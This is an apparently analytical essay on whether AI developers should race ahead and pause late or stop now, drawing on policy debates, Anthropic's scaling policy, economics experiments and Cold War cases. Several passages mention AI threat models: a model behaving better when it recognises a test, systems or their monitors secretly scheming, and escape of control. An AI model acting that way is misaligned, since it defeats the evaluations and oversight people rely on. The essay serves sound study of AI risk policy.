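A pause is more useful to a developer with a longer lead, so a careful developer might try to get ahead first and pause later. It would keep building until its systems were close to dangerous, then stop and use the time before its rivals caught up to make the next system safe. Some people who take the danger seriously prefer this plan to stopping now, and in November 2026 they argued about it with people who disagreed.

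### From the surgical pause to Plan C

Scott Alexander described an early form of the plan, called the "surgical pause", in a 2023 summary of an online debate about pausing AI. It holds that if the careful developers are a year ahead of everyone else, they can stop for a year in total without falling behind, so they should stop when it helps most. That is probably late in development, because researchers learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones and may be able to use those systems as assistants.

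Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, breaks the version of this strategy that Alexander now defends into four steps. Companies that consider misalignment a serious danger, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", race to widen their lead over the companies that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, unless only one of them is still in front. They then focus entirely on making one system as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

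How much the pause achieves depends on the length of the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a system at once carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that its developer can halve the risk every six months by moving everyone to safety work at this stage.

| Lead at the start of the pause | Risk when rivals catch up |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 19.5% |
| 1 month | 17.8% |
| 3 months | 14.1% |
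| 6 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 5% |

On public benchmarks, the leading company was about a week ahead in November 2026. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, expects in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month when it needs to pause. If several leading companies pause together, they can wait until the first company outside the group catches up, which could take much longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American group that included every company near the frontier could therefore cut the risk in this example to between 10% and 5%. But if the group left out a company two months behind, as Meta was in the spring, it could pause for only two months.

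CA23 claims that Anthropic is already following this strategy, and adds a last step. After the pause, the company would let its AI systems rapidly build better ones and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action that changes the situation decisively, for instance by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system. Without a step like this, the pause makes one system safer but doesn't stop a careless rival from building a dangerous one a few months later.

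### Knowing when to stop

A developer that plans to use its lead to pause has to know how long that lead is. It can test its rivals' public models but not the ones they keep internal. If it thinks its lead is six months and it is actually two, a rival will overtake it during the pause.

A developer could also lose its lead overnight if someone stole its model's weights, for example if Chinese spies copied an American company's best model. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting weights from the most capable states. RAND called that level of security "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A pause near the dangerous level would give spies more time to steal the company's most valuable model.

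The danger point may be even harder to identify than the lead. For example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their biological weapons risk is low, though passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

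Loss of control is probably harder to test for than the ability to help make a biological weapon, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A developer that waits for clear evidence may continue past the point of danger, but if it stops at the first ambiguous sign, it may use up its whole lead years too early, the mistake the strategy was meant to avoid.

It is also unclear when the developer should resume. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved, because people can't prove that a system is not secretly scheming, or that the systems monitoring it aren't. He uses this to argue against pausing until AI is safe, since such a pause would never end. Under the lead-then-pause strategy, the pause does end, but only because the developer releases what it has when rivals are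 about to catch up, even if it is still unsure whether the system is safe.

### The argument over stopping now

Alexander's *Against SURA* argues against the view that people who fear misalignment should stop building AI unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz quotes a definition of this view under which employees should resign even if they work on alignment or think their company is morally better than its competitors.

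Alexander distinguishes two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he supports. Plan C is everything people might do without one, including racing ahead and pausing late. He doubts that Plan A will happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for verifying an agreement, while Plan C needs frontier companies that take misalignment seriously. If those companies stop and their most worried employees resign, the remaining companies and employees will carry out Plan C.

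A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the odds. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Without a pause, the chance of survival is 60% if careful companies lead and 40% if they have stopped. If the careful companies keep going, the overall chance of survival is 63%. If they stop, the chance of a global pause has to rise from 10% to 46% to match that.

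Now suppose Plan C is nearly hopeless, with a 10% chance of survival if careful companies lead and 5% if they don't. The overall chance of survival is then 18% if they keep going, and stopping does equally well if it raises the chance of a global pause to only about 15%. People who expect Plan C to fail therefore have much less to lose by stopping, and can justify it even if they think their example would be much less persuasive.

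Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans. But he thinks Alexander is wrong to judge the effect of one more person or company following SURA by what would happen if everybody did. Plan C would suffer if every careful researcher left, but Mowshowitz expects that a few leaving and explaining why might help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure. One group can also campaign for stopping while another works on the fallback.

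Alexander and Mowshowitz also disagree about what a supporter of SURA has to believe. Alexander thinks the view makes sense only if some combination of four claims is true: alignment is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, so SURA could still be right if all four were false. He is unsure whether alignment under Plan C is nearly hopeless. Irving's reversible pause avoids part of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and can resume if nobody else pauses.

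Decker takes Alexander's side for an economic reason. He thinks companies can reduce the risk by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but that a company needs a lead and some market power to do either. He thinks that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and all would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are entirely independent of it.

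### Does stopping now waste the lead?

Decker also thinks that now is the wrong time to pause. He thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years. He argues that an AI system that tried would not survive the catastrophe, because nobody has the robots to keep the economy running without people. He considers a sudden leap in capabilities unlikely because each new generation of models has needed far more computing power. He expects people to look back on a pause at Claude Fable 5.2 the way they now see OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which he calls "rather silly".

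Decker could be right about the date, but three years is a confident forecast when researchers can't agree whether today's models have crossed a given threshold. His point about robots applies to a system that acts to preserve itself. It is less reassuring about a system that causes a catastrophe by accident, or about people who use AI to make a biological weapon, which he considers possible but unlikely.

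The argument about waste also assumes that a company can save its lead for later. Leads at the frontier in 2026 did not last long enough for that, and Anthropic lost its November lead even though it did not pause. If a company with a one-week lead doesn't pause this winter, it won't have an extra six weeks to use in 2028. It may, however, keep the revenue, staff and computing power that it would have lost by pausing, and these do carry over.

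The argument is stronger for a country. American developers have stayed ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, by seven months on average, so the United States has a lead to save. If American developers halted years before AI reached the dangerous level, they could use up that lead while their systems posed little danger, and have less time for caution later. They would lose less of it if Chinese developers slowed down without American models to follow.

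### Does leading speed up the race?

A developer has to build quickly to get ahead, and others learn from what it builds. Amodei admits this problem in his essay of 30 November, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy overall. He says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

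Someone who wants to lead and then pause has to weigh the time gained at the end against the time lost on the way. Suppose ordinary safety research halves the risk every two years, while safety work during a late pause halves it every six months, as in the table. If the developer's racing brings the dangerous level forward by a year, everyone loses half a halving of the risk. The developer needs a three-month lead to make up for that:

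| Lead won by racing | Risk without the race | Risk with the race and a late pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14.1% | 17.8% |
| 3 months | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 6 months | 14.1% | 10% |

The table starts from a 20% risk at the earlier date. In general, the lead must be at least a quarter as long as the acceleration. If leading brings the dangerous level forward by only a month, a lead of about a week is enough. Nobody knows how much any one company has accelerated the field. The comparison also assumes that someone equally careful would build the system a year later. If the alternative were a careless builder, racing would look better than it does here.

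Amodei calls his theory of how a leader makes others safer the "Race to the Top". In it, a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and attracts people who care about it, which pressures competitors to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

The actions of other developers and governments are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than recruiting stories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and some companies have since added similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. This account comes from Anthropic itself, which can't show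 how much would have happened anyway, but the order of events supports its claim of influence.

This influence is a reason to be at or near the frontier more than a reason to be first. Amodei notes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. A developer could therefore stay slightly behind, keep much of its influence and do less to speed up the others. But it would have no lead to use for a pause.

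### Everyone can think they are the careful one

Buterin compares Alexander's plan with a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur who wants the United States to dominate AI. The tweet is openly aggressive, while Alexander is thoughtful and regrets the situation. But Buterin argues that the two plans are effectively the same, because in both, people who believe they are good build powerful AI as fast as they can, before others do.

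He takes his standard from Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander praised debate as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Racing is symmetric, because any company or country that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same argument, and it can race just as fast if that trust is misplaced.

Suppose two equally capable companies each plan to get six months ahead of the other and then pause. At most one can succeed. If each speeds up whenever the other does, both may reach a dangerous level of capability early, with no lead and no time to pause. Even if both mean well, they would have to agree to stop together to prevent this.

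Alexander accepts much of this. In his reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that includes every government and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He concedes that those companies may fail to agree, but he objects to asking the better side to give up alone after bargaining has failed. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays on it because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

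Ben Pace answers with a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace doubts that the government should reward the citizens. He also imagines an employee whose AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

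Alexander's and Pace's comparisons differ in whether the better side adds to the danger. In Alexander's examples, Ukraine's army does not risk destroying Ukraine by fighting, and a good person on Twitter makes Twitter better. In Pace's examples, the better side creates the same kind of threat as its rival. AI resembles Pace's examples if a careful company's system could also escape control, and it resembles Alexander's if care removes most of that danger. But the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both groups, while no authority has that kind of power over all AI developers, which is why Alexander wants a fallback.

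In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction about Anthropic. He thinks the company looks very good to someone who believes the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. He thinks the outlook is grim, whichever company leads, for someone who believes the problems are well beyond those methods.

Self-interest makes it harder for a developer to judge how careful it is. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post from the same community, suggests that some people want the status of building superintelligence first and then persuade themselves that they would do it most safely. Sincere colleagues may adopt this attitude and become less willing to support alternatives. This is one observer's impression, though the incentive is easy to see. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company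 was winning, preparing to sell shares and describing a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf welcomes the warning about commercial races but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its rivals has some outside support. The AI Safety Index ranked it first, but OpenAI was close behind and received the same D+ for existential safety. The ranking gives Anthropic a reason to prefer itself to xAI or DeepSeek as the leader, but much less reason to race OpenAI.

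### Anthropic's promise to pause

Even a developer with a long lead and a clear danger point has to be willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that stopping gets harder the longer firms have raced. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best real test of that willingness so far, because the company promised in advance to stop and later withdrew the promise.

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide the safeguards its models' capabilities required. This differs from a conditional commitment in the sense used here, because it depended on what Anthropic's own models could do and not on whether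 competitors held back.

The promise had exceptions from the beginning. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that lowering them would then add little to the total risk. If Anthropic did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

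OpenAI introduced a similar exception in April 2025. Each exception is reasonable alone, but together they could let two companies lower their safeguards in turn, each citing the other.

Anthropic met the requirements of the next level of its safety policy, ASL-3, in May 2025. The required safeguards mainly protect against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and include filters that block dangerous requests and answers. One company could put them in place on its own. In this case, the policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, as Anthropic had hoped.

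Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce the clear evidence that might have persuaded other companies and governments to act. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

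Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, applied the replacement argument to the company's own promise when he told Time that stopping model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm requirements with public goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The company will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts will review it in some circumstances.

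According to Time, Anthropic's policy promises to delay development if its leaders conclude both that the company is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is close to the strategy of taking the lead and pausing later. However, Anthropic's own leaders make both judgements, and the promise does not apply when the company is tied for first place or slightly behind, as it has often been.

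Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. Its defenders can point out that the policy always contained exceptions, that Anthropic described it as a living document, and that it announced and explained the change. These points answer a charge of deception well, but they are less reassuring in practice, because people make such promises for the moment when they become hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached the levels at which it expected that to happen. Anyone relying on a leading company to stop at the right time has to expect that it could again cite ambiguous evidence, an unhelpful government and competitors who are still going as reasons to continue.

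### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published an open letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the letter as a challenge to the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. The signers object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

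According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the organisers accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitment to pause alone, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, along with Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

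The breadth of this coalition shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's account of itself, but it doesn't show that they agree on what the company should do instead. Someone who wants AI built faster has no reason to want the old pause commitment back. The signers share Buterin's objection, applied to one company. They fear a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", in the words of the centre's director Dan Hendrycks.

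Anthropic does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. Amodei's essay came twelve days later and addressed some of the same complaints. He still rejected a complete stop, but proposed laws that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

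That proposal complicates the lead-then-pause strategy. A company a few weeks ahead might hope to turn its small lead into a large one by using its best model to speed up work on the next. Waiting would make this harder for every company if it were compulsory, but only for Anthropic if it were voluntary.

### Six weeks in the winter of 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release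 of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

This counts against the view that a leading company will never slow down unless the others do. Six weeks was several times Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on public benchmarks. Investors did not punish the company either. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

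Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is weaker evidence that the company would stop near the dangerous level, because the pause was short, the company chose its own terms, and outsiders can't easily check what it gave up. On LessWrong, one reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of training and be using its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

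A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to permanently stop. He argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds quickly and only 60% when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. This holds only if Anthropic's system replaces the other company's. If both companies build, and either system can independently cause the catastrophe, the chance that both turn out well is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, lower than the 60% if Anthropic stops.

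By January, OpenAI or Google may have released a stronger model. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to extend the delay while behind a competitor, which its promise to delay when it leads does not cover.

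## In experiments, do others follow the one who holds back first?

A pause like Anthropic's would lower the risk much more if other developers slowed down in response. We can't test this directly on the AI industry, but economists have run many laboratory games in which one player chooses first and the others see that choice before choosing. The others do respond, though usually by less than the leader gave up. In most of these games, a player who cared only about money would ignore the leader.

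### Paying into a shared pot

In a public-good game, each player can keep money or pay it into a pot that benefits everyone. *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Gächter and Renner, 2014) uses a typical version. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of them. A token therefore earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who paid it in, which makes the game a four-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 20 if nobody pays in and 32 if everyone pays in everything.

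Many people pay anyway, as long as others do. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would pay into such a pot for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who paid more when others paid more. About 30% paid nothing, whatever the others paid.

These shares give a rough estimate of what a leader gains or loses. A leader who contributes one token loses 0.6 and gains 0.4 for each follower who does the same. With three followers, the leader breaks even if, on average, half of them match the contribution in full. But most of the conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others' average, so a typical leader should lose a little.

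In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007) had one member of each group contribute first. Groups of four played 16 rounds with 25 tokens each. Contributions were higher than when everybody chose at once, and higher still when the leader could exclude people from the group. A company that merely pauses sets an example but lacks this power to punish. When groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

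*Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled the data from 14 such studies, covering 369 groups. It included only experiments that assigned the leader at random, so the results don't depend on what sort of person volunteers to go first. Having a leader raised contributions, and the increase lasted. Followers matched only part of the leader's contribution, so leaders earned less than their followers. Some of the studies had found no significant increase on their own, so the pooled result is more informative than any one of them.

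Gächter and Renner studied why people follow a leader. They ran 24 groups, half of them with a leader, and paid players for correctly guessing what the others would contribute. The leader's first contribution strongly affected how much followers expected one another to contribute and how much they contributed themselves. In later rounds, followers gave more weight to other followers' past contributions than to the leader's current one, so a leader who contributed little at first could do little to raise contributions later. If developers behave similarly, a pause after years of racing may change their expectations of each other less than an early pause would have.

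### Profiting at everyone's cost

In a public-bad game, players profit from something that harms the whole group. This is closer to building a risky AI system, because cooperating means refraining from doing damage. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) describes a version in which five players each divide 20 tokens between two projects. A token in the harmful project pays its owner 0.7 but costs every member of the group 0.1, including the owner. A token in the harmless project pays 0.4. Each player earns 4 if everyone puts all their tokens in the harmful project and 8 if nobody uses it.

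One player, picked at random, moves first as the leader. The leader loses 0.2 for each token they keep out of the harmful project and gains 0.1 for each token a follower keeps out. To break even, the leader needs the four followers to cut back, on average, half as much as the leader does.

In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) had 12 groups of five people each play ten rounds with a leader and ten without. The leaders were working with the experimenters, who had told them to set very good examples. Followers put 13% less into the harmful project when there was a leader. The leaders also benefited from this reduction, but not enough to recover all of the cost of going first.

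Suppose everyone would put 18 tokens into the harmful project without a leader, and the leader puts in only 3. The leader gives up 3 points a round. If each follower then cuts back by 13%, or 2.3 tokens, the leader recovers 0.9 points and is left 2.1 points worse off, while each follower is 1.7 points better off. The group as a whole gains, as it did in the experiment according to the 2000 working-paper version. Going first can therefore make sense for a developer that cares about everyone's risk, even if it leaves the developer's owners worse off.

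*Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) reports a later experiment in which the leaders chose freely. Nineteen groups of five played ten rounds in which restraint cost the leader as much as anyone else, and ten in which it cost the leader nothing. The table compares the first ten rounds of the two experiments.

| Leader | Leader's tokens in the harmful project | Each follower's tokens |
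|---|---|---|
| Told to set a very good example (Moxnes and van der Heijden) | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Free to choose, restraint costly | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| Free to choose, restraint costless | 10.6 | 15.2 |

Followers behaved almost the same in all three cases, although the leaders behaved very differently. At least at first, having a leader seems to have mattered more than how much the leader held back. Van der Heijden and Moxnes conclude that two countries holding back halfway would probably achieve more than one country holding back completely.

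Round by round, followers did hold back more when the leader held back more, especially when restraint was costly. Each token the leader held back went with a cut of 0.20 tokens by each follower if restraint was costly, and only 0.08 if it was free. Even the larger response is well below the 0.5 that the leader needs to break even. But the difference suggests that rivals would respond more to a pause that visibly cost a company something than to the withholding of a model it had little hope of selling.

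The leaders also became less restrained. They set good examples at first but then moved towards what their followers were doing, even when they lost nothing by holding back.

### When missing a target hurts everyone

In the games described so far, every token does the same amount of good or harm. AI may instead have a danger point, beyond which everybody suffers a sudden loss. Economists study such thresholds with collective-risk games, in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avert a disaster.

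Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the first well-known version in 2008. Six players each started with €40 and could pay in up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group failed to collect €120, every player risked losing whatever they had kept. Players contributed much more when they considered that loss nearly certain. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

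Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that uncertainty about where the danger begins can be even more damaging. Their groups of ten could make non-binding pledges before paying. Most groups averted the disaster when they knew they needed 150 tokens, and they also did well when only the size of the loss was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens.

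This is because a known target makes each contribution decisive. Suppose a disaster costs each player €15 and a token costs €1. If the group needs 150 tokens and has 149, a player who adds one more saves €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, the same token lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays, so a selfish player keeps the euro. The situation is therefore something like an assurance game when the target is known and a prisoner's dilemma when it is uncertain.

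In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. Groups often succeeded when it was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. This is a bad sign for voluntary restraint in AI, because developers struggle to tell whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Research that locates the danger more precisely could do more to spread restraint than one company's example.

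### People in a simulated AI race

Unlike these experiments, the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) has a winner. The 340 people who completed it played online in pairs. Each ran a company and, in every round, chose safe or unsafe development at the same time as their rival. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half and brought a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

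The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of its choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People chose unsafe development only slightly less often when the risk was higher. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The rules help explain this. In a nine-round race, two companies that always play safe earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the company can expect about 99 points. A company that always plays safe against a rival that never does earns just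 5.4 points. Because the winner takes the whole prize, a company that holds back first stands to lose far more than a player who did so in the public-bad game.

People's choices depended strongly on what their rival had just done. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it as after a safe choice. A player with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe choice would have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Restraint seems to spread in the same way, since a safe choice by one player made a safe reply more likely.

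This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with leaders. Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern after their two planned hypotheses had failed. They also did not assign anyone's choices at random, so the pattern may not be causal. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of the four regressions that included a player's position in the race.

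### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

They also differed in whether they followed their rival. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which mostly played safe whatever its rival did. Claude Opus 5 based its choices almost entirely on the risk level, choosing unsafe development nearly always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

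In separate races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

These results are poor evidence of how companies would behave. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may also be unable to follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

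### From players to AI developers

The group sizes in these games are fairly realistic, since most leadership experiments use three to six players and about seven companies are near the frontier. But in a public-bad game, each follower who cuts back a little reduces the harm a little, whereas one AI company that keeps racing can advance the frontier alone. If each of six rivals has an even chance of following a pause, three will follow on average, but at least one will almost certainly carry on, as in the earlier calculation about replacement. The average response in these experiments therefore overstates how much a lone pause would slow the frontier.

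Secrecy also makes following harder. The experimenters showed every player exactly what the leader had done, and players in the simulated race saw each other's choices after every round. But a developer may reasonably doubt that a company has really stopped when it announces a pause, and an example that people doubt should persuade fewer of them than one everybody can check.

AI companies have much more at stake than the students in the simulated race, which could make them either less or more likely to follow a leader who holds back. The students could earn a bonus of at most £5, so following a good example cost them very little. An AI company could lose billions, and its managers answer to investors. But a student who ignored the leader also risked only a few pounds, whereas a company that ignores a justified warning may share in a catastrophe. Developers who believe the danger is real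 also have a reason to fear a rival's carelessness, which the students lacked because a setback in the simulated race hurt only the winner.

The players were also anonymous and, in the games with leaders, could not talk to one another. A company that pauses can explain its reasons, publish its evidence and offer to extend the pause if others join. The results from games with silent leaders may therefore understate what a developer could achieve by combining a pause with such an offer.

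## What happened when states, scientists and companies held back alone?

States and scientists have held back with far more at stake than the players in these games, and some of them did explain their reasons and offer to continue if others joined. Four cases from the Cold War and the early days of genetic engineering are worth comparing with OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 on who held back and why, what their rivals did and built, how long the restraint lasted and whether an agreement followed.

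### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers about the proposal. Eight of them met in late October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and all opposed it.

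They disagreed about the terms. Six favored unilateral restraint. They thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, and hoped its example would help limit the destructiveness of war. They doubted that an American hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union ever used one. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed something close to a conditional commitment. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected to detect any violation, because a country would have to test the bomb and instruments could pick up the test from far away.

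On 31 January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead with developing the hydrogen bomb, so historians can only estimate what restraint would have done. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much weaker bomb, partly powered by fusion, on 12 August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955.

In his 1976 book *The Advisors*, Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, estimated what would have happened if the United States had waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the worst case he found plausible, Soviet scientists would have worked as fast as they really did, and the Americans would have started only after the Soviet test of August 1953. York concluded that the Americans would still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon after.

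The dates roughly support his claim. The American effort took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. An equally fast effort starting in August 1953 would have finished in May 1956, six months after the Soviet test. The United States would have had more than a thousand atomic bombs in the meantime. This assumes that American physicists would have found the crucial design idea as quickly as they did in 1951.

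In the case York considered most probable, the Soviet bomb would also have come later, because no American test would have spurred Soviet scientists on or given them anything to learn from. That delay is less certain. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of an American test, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain. He also thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way.

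A similar argument about AI took place in the comments on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that if the United States slows down alone, the gap with China narrows and both countries have less slack for safety when they most need it. York's worst case fits this, since a three-year lead would have become a six-month deficit. Another commenter, Larks, replied that the follower may slow down too if it has been copying the leader, as in York's most probable case. Shulman partly agreed, but he expected the gap to close overall and thought the follower would slow down mostly in the early stages, when it matters less.

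York makes a good case that waiting would have done the United States little harm. The advisers' other hope, that the Soviet Union would follow a good example, has much weaker support.

### Biological weapons, 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for an agreement, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. A government review had found that the weapons added little to American security, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so a country that already had nuclear weapons stood to lose if the technology spread.

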